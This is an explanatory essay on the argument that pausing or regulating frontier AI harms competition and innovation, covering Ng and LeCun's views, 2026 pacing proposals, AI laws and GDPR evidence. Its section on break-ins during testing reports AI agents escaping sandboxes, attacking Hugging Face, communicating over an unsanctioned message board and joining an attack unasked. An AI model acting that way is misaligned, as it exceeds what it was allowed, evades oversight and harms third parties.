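# The argument that pausing or heavily regulating frontier AI would harm competition and innovation

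## Proposals to pause, pace or regulate frontier AI

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and heads of AI companies have asked governments to halt, slow or supervise the development of the most capable AI systems. One economic objection is that a pause or heavy regulation would protect the largest companies and delay useful technology. Its best-known advocates are Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the teaching company Coursera, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years.

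The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company that has one is a leader, and a company whose best model is some months behind is a follower. Economists also distinguish incumbents, which are already established in a market, from entrants, which are trying to get in. A follower in AI may also be an enormous incumbent with decades of revenue. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. Entrants often build on one because training a comparable model from scratch would be far too expensive.

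### A halt

A pause is a halt to training or releasing models above a certain level, either for a set time or until developers meet some condition. The idea became famous through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks. The institute published it on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and has since counted 31,810 signatures. The signatories include Elon Musk and two of the field's most prominent academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

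The Future of Life Institute's letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. The letter did not explain how anyone would verify compliance, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time. Under its terms, labs could keep refining existing systems and train new ones up to GPT-4's level. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced efforts might "at some point" need to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, and responded, "We agree. That point is now."

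No leading lab stopped, and no government ordered one to. That May, the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded the campaign group PauseAI in Utrecht, which took up a stricter version of the demand. PauseAI wants an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would let developers train general AI systems only if they can guarantee the systems' safety.

### Permission before training or release

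PauseAI's condition amounts to an approval rule, also called licensing, under which a developer legally needs permission before training or releasing a model. It is less strict than a general halt because a developer that satisfies the regulator can carry on. In 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

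The United States has no such law, though in 2026 it came close to having one in practice. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House began to consider government review of the most capable systems before release. CSIS reports that the order issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme. In the same month, however, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic suspended both models for all users for several weeks to comply. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Officials did this with few rules and little transparency, which is in one respect worse for a developer than a licensing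 statute, because a statute would at least set out what an applicant has to show.

### Pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. The idea went from marginal to central in the debate within a few months of 2026. In June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On July 28 employees of several rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,171 signatories at one count and 1,324 at a later one given by Willison, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's founders.

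The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed for deliberate pacing. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". OpenAI's response, in The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

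By September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the slowing to begin, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, he argued that AI systems had started to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. Second, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies continue training but take adequate time to make each model safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

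Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-level access to check safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to this step immediately. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult among competitors and would need government support. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as calling regulation of all US frontier companies the "most effective method of pacing", because it also covers those that would not cooperate.

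The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to *The problem with slowing down AI*, an Associated Press report in The Times of Israel. The easiest would be a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He ranked full pacing or a pause, under which governments would substantially limit the overall rate of development, as the hardest.

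Amodei, the leading advocate of pacing, thus regards a pause as the most remote part of his own scheme. He also thinks the 2023 letter "made little sense" when it appeared, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, and he says an extra year or two would be far better spent now. His sequel two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), still calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". It sets out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing with audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. Ng and LeCun first aimed the economic objection at a halt, and an argument that defeats a six-month stop does not automatically defeat slower progress, so the case against pacing has to be made separately.

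Within 48 hours, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's SpaceXAI had endorsed Amodei's essay, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to take in evaluators too, and wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Musk qualified his support, saying that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding capabilities back would be a much weaker measure than the one Amodei described, since a company could still use the withheld model to build the next one.

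Others refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix agents that fail to do what people ask, because people will not want them. Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to wait. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said a company should stop to repair an unsafe product and otherwise "run as fast as they can". *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports both positions. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, wrote that Amodei's plan would let a handful of powerful labs in one country set the standards and the speed for everyone. President Trump also opposed a slowdown.

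The measures that followed were voluntary. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and, according to The American Conservative, is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judges that evaluators have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

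### What the laws require

Legislators have mostly chosen disclosure rules, which are lighter than any of these proposals. They require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but not to get permission. The rules usually apply to models above a compute threshold, which is a set number of calculations used in training. CSIS finds that in the American states, the heaviest bills failed and the ones close to existing industry practice passed.

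California's S.B. 1047 was the best known of the failed bills. It would have required developers to do much more than publish information, including being able to shut a covered model down completely, a provision known as the kill switch. It would also have placed obligations on auditors and on companies that supply computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan have left the kill switch out.

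A year later Newsom signed S.B. 53, by the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. It applies to models whose training, including later modifications, took more than 10^26 calculations. *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck) lists the duties. A large developer, one with over $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A catastrophic risk is one of a single incident that kills or seriously injures 50 or more people or does $1 billion of damage, where a model has given expert help with a weapon, committed what would be a serious crime, or escaped its developer's control. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report concerns and sets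 fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not prescribe any particular test, and a developer that has published its documents can release its model without waiting for the state to respond. S.B. 53 is in force, and *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in September 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is close to a copy. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Large developers may not build or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file at the Department of Financial Services. The statement covers owners, addresses and contact people, and Gluck describes the scheme as a form of registration, though it resembles a licence. The act's duties begin on January 1, 2027. Illinois has since approved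 S.B. 315, which goes further by requiring evaluation by outsiders. In November 2026 politicians were still arguing over whether a federal law should override such state laws.

The European Union's AI Act, enacted in 2024, goes further. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American line. The European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing such risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since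 August 2025. On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Providers can still release a model without asking first, but the Commission's ability to pull it from the market afterwards gives it much of the power of a licensing authority.

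### Harm to competition and harm to innovation

Opponents of these measures often conflate two claims. They say a pause or a heavy rule would reduce competition, leaving fewer companies able to enter or survive, less pressure on those that remain, and higher prices or worse terms for customers. They also say it would reduce innovation, delaying or preventing better models and the products and discoveries that depend on them. But innovation can also come from new uses of existing models. Amodei has said that companies are now "making use of maybe only 5% or 10%" of the value AI could provide even if its development froze. The figure is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a good deal of innovation could continue during a halt to training.

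The pause proposed in the 2023 letter could have slowed innovation while increasing competition. If every lab had obeyed the letter, its ceiling would have stopped OpenAI at once, because only OpenAI had released a model at GPT-4's level. Google, Anthropic and others could have kept training until they reached that level. Six months later, the public would have had nothing better than GPT-4, but it might have been able to buy a comparable model from several companies instead of one. That gain in competition is uncertain, because OpenAI could have spent the six months on chips, hiring and research that the letter did not cover, and regained its lead as soon as the pause ended.

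## The objection as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun state it

Ng and LeCun replied to the Future of Life Institute's letter in early April 2023, in an online conversation they called "Why the 6-Month AI Pause Is a Bad Idea". VentureBeat reported that thousands of people watched it. Most of what either man has since said on the subject developed from that conversation, although they hardly discussed competition, which is now one of their main themes.

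### The argument of April 2023

Ng and LeCun first acknowledged that AI systems could do harm by being biased, making things up and producing toxic text, but neither believed that an AI system might escape human control and overpower everyone. Ng thought this would first require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across all intellectual tasks, and he expected that to take decades. The system would then have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to hurt them, which he considered implausible "for decades or maybe centuries".

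LeCun's doubts were about the technology. He estimated that models like GPT-4 had learned from about a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day about 22,000 years to read. Yet no machine could learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a teenager can, or clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher. He concluded that such models understood the world only superficially. He expected machines with a different design to surpass people in every domain within the next few decades. He thought that anyone clever enough to build a superintelligent machine could also give it good objectives. He added that the urge to dominate is a trait of social species, and that a machine would have no reason to acquire it.

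LeCun regarded debates about the safety of advanced AI as premature because nobody had a blueprint for it. He said nobody can design seat belts for a car that does not exist, or a safe jet engine before the airplane has been invented. He has a point, since engineers learn how a machine fails mostly by building and running it, so a halt also delays what they learn about safety. But this method works only if the early failures are small. Early cars killed people a few at a time, and their makers could study each crash. People who fear advanced AI think its first serious failure might be too large to recover from, and the seat-belt analogy does not address that concern unless such systems are far away.

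The next premise is that better models bring large benefits. Ng pointed to new uses in education, health care and coaching, and argued that a model better than GPT-4 would improve all of them. A pause would therefore withhold something valuable from many people, and he thought it would add little safety, since AGI might be 30 or 50 years away. Ng can consistently hold that a six-month delay matters for the benefits but not for safety, because useful applications help people every month, while an extra six months of preparation matters little if the danger is 50 years away. The preparation would matter more if the danger were two years away, since six months would then be a quarter of the time left.

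Labs and countries were competing hard, and Ng thought it impractical to ask labs to slow down. The alternative was for governments to impose a pause, but he called a law to do so "really terrible innovation policy" because it would hold back a technology that governments did not fully understand. He preferred more safety research, transparency, auditing and public money for basic research. He did not say whether the law should require the transparency and auditing. If it should, he was asking for something like the disclosure rules that several American states have since adopted, and his case against a pause does not obviously apply to those rules.

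Ng made the claim about competition the following week, in a summary for his readers titled *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (Ng, 2023). He wrote that a pause was unworkable unless governments intervened, and that intervention "would have an even worse impact on competition and innovation", but he did not explain how it would hurt competition. In the conversation itself, both men had described a healthy market. When someone in the audience asked whether a few companies would end up owning the most advanced models, LeCun answered no, and Ng was only a little concerned because he saw the business of building language models as "hypercompetitive". LeCun also correctly predicted that OpenAI's lead would not last. OpenAI now shares the frontier with Anthropic and Google.

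That December, Ng described a mechanism at a US Senate forum. He said large companies hype fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" against new entrants (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). His claim is about regulation in general and who would write it. It does not explain why a halt that stopped the leader first would reduce competition.

### Products and research

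In the 2023 conversation, LeCun supported regulating AI products that reach the public but opposed regulating research and development. He said governments already intervene when drugs, airplanes and cars endanger people, and should do the same with AI products. But he argued that restricting research would leave everyone with less of the knowledge that makes technology safer.

Someone in the audience asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun distinguished real harm from potential and imagined harm. If a small-scale trial of a product revealed real harm, he would stop that product's deployment, but not AI research. He pointed out that early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and that there were no traffic signals. Safety improved gradually, and eventually a regulatory agency made sure of it.

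LeCun's examples allow for more regulation than he seems to want. Two of the three, drugs and aircraft, need strict regulatory approval before they can be sold. Drug regulators also supervise trials on patients long before a drug goes on sale. LeCun's own condition is much weaker because it applies only after a trial has hurt someone.

The distinction is also hard to apply to the pause he was arguing against. LeCun complained in the same conversation that OpenAI had turned from an open research lab into a secretive company, and that GPT-4 and its successors were product development, not research. That is the work the letter would have stopped. If he objected that an unfinished product has not reached anyone, his principle would protect everything a company does before release, including training, testing and internal use of a new model, whether or not it is research.

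Ng agreed with LeCun about research, with one exception. Signatories of the letter had compared their proposal to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different sources). Ng thought those rules were a good idea because such an experiment might create a new disease that escaped from the laboratory, and no government could shut off the pathogen. He saw no realistic risk of AI escaping, and thought governments could make companies shut down their servers if something did go wrong.

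Ng's opposition to regulating AI research rests on two factual claims, and would be weaker if either were false. The claim about servers is true of a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but not of the open-weight models that he and LeCun both champion, because a government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A Korean commentary, Newspim's *AI속도 조절론과 한국의 선택*, describes the same limit on emergency shut-off switches, which are also of little use against agents that have already spread into other systems. The claim about escape held until the summer of 2026.

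### The argument in 2026

Amodei's call for a slower pace brought both men back into the debate that September. At Sciences Po in Paris on the 16th, LeCun responded that large language models are very limited and are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) observed that his quarrel with Amodei is therefore as much about the technology as about the risk. A day later, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was stoking them for publicity and to shape regulation. Constantin noted that Ng had put the odds of AI causing human extinction within a century at about one in 10 million in his 2023 Senate statement, and that his wording had barely changed since.

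In October, Ng said more about motives at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. According to NDTV Profit (2026), he argued that frightening claims about AI get companies talked about, persuade investors that the technology is powerful, and help win rules that keep out cheaper, freely available models. He also acknowledged that engineers have important work to do to bring AI systems under control.

LeCun was blunter: he told Fortune that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and he called Amodei "deluded" and "crazy" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction, according to De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. In a speech in Seoul on 12 October, he opposed slowing AI development and argued that AI improves gradually and in many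 separate fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). On 22 November he wrote on X that Amodei had been hyping the dangers since GPT-2, a 2019 model, to get open models outlawed and stay in control. He likened this to Ottoman restrictions on printing. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported the post alongside Amodei's July statement that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

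The most obvious change is in how Ng and LeCun talk about their opponents. In 2023 LeCun thought that few of the letter's signatories really believed in sudden extinction and that others had reasonable concerns, and he spoke warmly of Bengio, who had signed. Ng described people who exaggerated AI's abilities as mostly "well-meaning". By 2026 both attributed the warnings largely to the motives of the people giving them. LeCun has accused Amodei both of being deluded and of hyping the danger to gain control. These explanations do not fit together well, because a deluded man believes in the danger and one who hypes it to gain control need not. Someone could do both, but each charge needs its own evidence.

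Their opponents have changed too. The 2023 letter came from a nonprofit and drew heavily on academics, whereas the people now asking for a slower pace run the companies that would have to slow down. This makes the charge of self-interest more natural. Amodei now shares Ng's premise that competing labs will not slow down by themselves, but he concludes that governments should help them slow down together, while Ng concluded that nobody should try. They differ because Amodei thinks the danger is close.

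LeCun still wants regulation to address concrete applications and leave pure research alone, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026).

### Break-ins during testing

The events of 2026 made that line harder to defend. According to Newspim, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had no malice and pursued the goal of their test by means no one had foreseen. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests.

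Hugging Face was a bystander to another company's experiment. A regulator with authority only over products that reach the public would have had no reason to look at the test beforehand, and LeCun's condition for stopping a product would not have applied, because nobody had deployed one. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that this exemption puts the break-ins beyond the Act's reach, The Next Web reported in October 2026.

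Both men reply that these were failures of engineering. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what their makers asked, that the sandboxes (the closed environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed", and that the incidents were "totally preventable". He thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. At the NDTV summit, Ng attributed the Hugging Face attack to "engineering problems to be solved" and credited OpenAI with now taking the security of agents much more seriously. He said that nobody controls airplanes perfectly, but that engineers made them safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that AI is in the middle of that process.

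They are right about the sandboxes. In Anthropic's four cases, the researchers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A properly isolated network would have prevented all four. But Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, also found fault with the models, which had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the evaluator METR (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in the OpenAI case had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack without being asked to. LeCun's description is accurate only in that the agents were pursuing a goal people had given them.

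It is also hard to reconcile with what he said a few months earlier. In an interview summarised in cnyes' *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, LeCun called large language models inherently unsafe and doubted that anyone could make them reliable. He argued that existing training methods only make dangerous output less likely, and that nobody can guarantee that an agent built on such a model will not do something with unforeseeable consequences. He mentioned coding agents that had wiped hard drives by mistake.

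The two positions are compatible if safety comes from the sandbox rather than the model, since an unreliable agent in a sound sandbox cannot hurt anyone outside it. But then the public's safety during testing depends on sandboxes built by companies that LeCun considers bad at cybersecurity. This is a fairly strong argument for having outside bodies set and check containment standards, which would regulate research and development. The comparison with aviation supports the same conclusion, because airlines became safe through both engineering and oversight by accident investigators and regulators, who could force manufacturers to fix the problems they found.

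Ng's exception for recombinant DNA now seems to cover AI as well. He approved of containment rules in biology because an experiment could escape from the laboratory, and AI experiments have now escaped. He could fairly answer that a break-in at a software platform is much easier to repair than an epidemic, so the rules for AI should be lighter. Containment rules also would not require a pause, because a company could train models of any size as long as it tested them securely. The break-ins are good evidence for regulating some work before release, but much weaker evidence for a halt.

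Ng also suggested in New Delhi that the law should hold people responsible for what their AI does, just as we blame the person and not the hammer when someone dents a wall. Otherwise, he said, companies will be tempted to blame a rogue AI. Such liability would cover tests as well as products. A developer that has to pay for damage has a reason to build better sandboxes, and no official needs to approve its experiments. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the possible damage exceeds what the developer could pay, as in the cases that Amodei worries about.

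### What became of the forecasts

Much of the 2023 argument depended on advanced AI being a long way off. LeCun said that year that language models "can't really plan at all". In January 2024 he told TIME (*Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk*) that they could not really reason either, and could plan only things they had been trained on.

This has turned out to be wrong for abstract work. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 속도조절, 기득권 유지 의도 혼재… 터미네이터 세상 안 온다* (2026) mentions that in September 2026 AI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics. According to Newspim, Anthropic says its model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

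LeCun has adjusted his position. In Seoul, Park reported, he said that current AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. He explained that models trained to predict the next word excel where sequences are predictable, as they are in code and mathematics, and that most of the real world is much less predictable. This is a large exception in an argument with Amodei, because Amodei's case for urgency rests on recursive self-improvement and AI systems are themselves software. A model can be very good at improving that software even if it can't do everyday physical tasks.

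LeCun's account has held up better on physical tasks. He gave the same examples in Seoul as in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026): no robot can do what a 10-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere without human help. If AGI has to include such abilities, it has not arrived, and the forecast that it would take decades could still come true. Ng's forecast of 30 to 50 years already looks much too long for intellectual work. LeCun also predicted, in the interview summarised by cnyes, that by early 2027 everyone will find it obvious that AI needs a fundamentally new design.

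The bigger weakness is the inference that harm is distant because AGI is distant. Ng argued that an AI could not escape until it had reached general intelligence and could outwit billions of people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to outwit only the designers of one test environment, and as far as anyone knows they had no urge to dominate. Their escape was much smaller than the one Ng described, and it gives no direct support to forecasts of extinction. But it does show that an AI system can get out of its developer's control and damage someone else's property decades earlier than Ng expected. LeCun can still maintain that the really dangerous machines will be built differently and that it is too early to design safeguards for them, but it is plainly not too early to design safeguards for the agents that companies are running today.

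### Interests

Ng and LeCun both have money and reputation at stake. In 2023 LeCun was a vice-president of Meta, which trailed OpenAI and had just released its model LLaMA to researchers. Restrictions on releasing models would have hurt Meta's strategy. But a pause might have helped Meta catch up, so commercial interest does not fully explain why he opposed it.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the consequences of actions. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos, Observer reported. It has a great deal to gain if people come to see language models as a dead end. LeCun also advises Project Tapestry, an effort to build a shared open model. Yet he does not always take the side that suits his company. When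 the US government restricted Anthropic's most advanced models in June, he objected, even though Anthropic is a rival whose chief executive he despises. TechCentral.ie quoted him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

Ng co-founded Coursera and founded DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to work with AI. More people take such courses when good models are cheap and easy to build on, and fewer would if the public came to see AI as a menace.

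LeCun said in May, "Don't listen to CEOs," because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful (Capacity, *'Don't listen to CEOs'*, 2026). The same reasoning would disqualify LeCun, who chairs a company with a competing product, and Ng as well. It would not disqualify everyone who warns about AI, since they include academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people in the debate who know how these systems work.

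A person's motive is a reason to check their claims, and some claims are easier to check than others. Whether a rule costs a small company more than a large one, or whether a lead survives a pause, does not depend on who raised the question. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million is harder to check because it is a personal judgement, as are the much higher estimates from people at Anthropic. For such estimates, it is reasonable to ask what the person giving them stands to gain.

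## How compliance costs fall on large and small developers

A small company usually pays more, relative to its size, than a large one to follow the same rule. Much of the work is the same however much a company sells, such as reading the law, writing a safety plan, talking to lawyers and setting up a way to report incidents. Economists call the expense of this work a fixed cost. If it comes to F a year and the company sells q units a year, it adds F/q to the cost of each unit, so a company that sells a hundred times as many units pays a hundredth as much per unit.

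Suppose a rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. The smaller company would need investors willing to cover this cost until it grew. If a potential entrant would keep 50 cents of each dollar of sales after the cost of running its models, it would need $20 million of revenue just to pay for the rule. If it doesn't expect to sell that much, it will stay out of the market.

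Compliance can cost a small company more than a large one, even in absolute terms. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) gives an example from California's privacy rules. The state's economists assumed that a business could assess the risks of its data processing in 120 hours, using its own staff at an average of $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 in total. Many small businesses have no such staff and would hire consultants. At a market rate of $148 an hour, the same assessment costs $17,760.

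A fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so the companies that stay in the market have no immediate reason to raise their prices. The harm to competition comes later, from companies that close or never start. Economists can't directly count the companies that never started, so they compare a market before and after a rule. They have done this most thoroughly for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law.

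### Evidence from European data protection law

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to any company that processes the personal data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, and it allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janßen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. Over a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%. In their model, a developer guesses how much an app will earn and builds it if the guess exceeds the cost of development. The GDPR raised that cost. It also reduced expected earnings, because developers now needed users' consent to process their data, which limited targeted advertising. Developers therefore did not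 build some apps that they would have built without the law.

Developers often guess wrong about which apps will succeed, so the missing apps included many that would have done well. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers' benefit from apps, beyond what they pay, would be 32% lower in the long run. They also found that apps launched after the law had more users on average, which fits the fixed-cost mechanism because an app needs a larger audience to cover a larger fixed cost.

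These effects are very large, and there is some reason to doubt their exact size. The law reached developers all over the world, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps that it did not affect. Without a good comparison group, anything else that changed in the app market in mid-2018 could look like an effect of the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built. These shares are small compared with the loss of a third of all apps, but they leave out developers who had quit, and a single developer may have withdrawn many apps.

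Two other studies examined the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) followed more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) followed over 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. Google significantly increased its market share, while every other vendor lost share or kept the same share.

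Per-unit compliance costs explain only part of this. Peukert and colleagues point out that under the GDPR a website can be jointly responsible for what its vendors do with visitors' data. A website owner who can't check a vendor's practices has good reason to choose a famous one with a large legal department. Similarly, a bank that fears liability for the AI model it uses may prefer to buy from a leading developer, even if a smaller one has complied with every rule. Exempting small developers from the rules would not help them with such a customer, and might make it more nervous.

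The objection depends heavily on how long the concentration lasted. Peukert and colleagues' data stop in November 2018, so they can't show whether Google kept its gains. Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, about seven months after they began, but that the effect persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most. This suggests that a rule does more lasting harm to competition where companies expect officials to enforce it, and governments are likely to watch frontier AI closely.

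### Exempting small developers

The GDPR applied even to people who had written a single app in their spare time. The main reply to the objection is that frontier AI laws don't have to cover such developers, because legislators can exempt small companies. California and New York do this by setting one threshold for the model and another for the company.

The threshold for a model is 10^26 calculations of training compute. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) note that an Nvidia A100, widely used for training at the time of GPT-4, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 calculations in a week. Reaching the threshold would take about 10,000 of these chips running at full speed for a year. Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and partly because it tracks cost. Developers that train above the threshold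 can usually cover the expense of reporting.

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have to report on their models and on serious incidents, but they do not need a safety plan. According to Gluck, California's civil penalties apply only to large developers. New York also exempts universities' academic research and charges large developers for the cost of running its registration scheme.

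Most AI start-ups are far below both thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers. For example, a start-up that sells legal software built on Claude has no duties under New York's law, however large it grows.

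Legislators have also tried thresholds based on spending. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 set its threshold at $100 million in training costs (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used the same amount for a developer's computing costs. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, this would have covered developers that train very large models without earning revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Legislators then agreed to replace the spending threshold with the $500 million revenue threshold (National Law Review, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*).

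The change was good for entrants but bad for safety. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can pay for compliance, but a poor measure of whether its models are dangerous. A developer with $3 billion from investors and no customers can train the same model as one with $3 billion in sales. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. By that standard, a compute threshold should decide which models the law covers, and a revenue threshold should at most decide how much paperwork the developer has to do. California and New York roughly follow this principle, but they also exempt smaller developers from having a safety plan, which is much more than paperwork.

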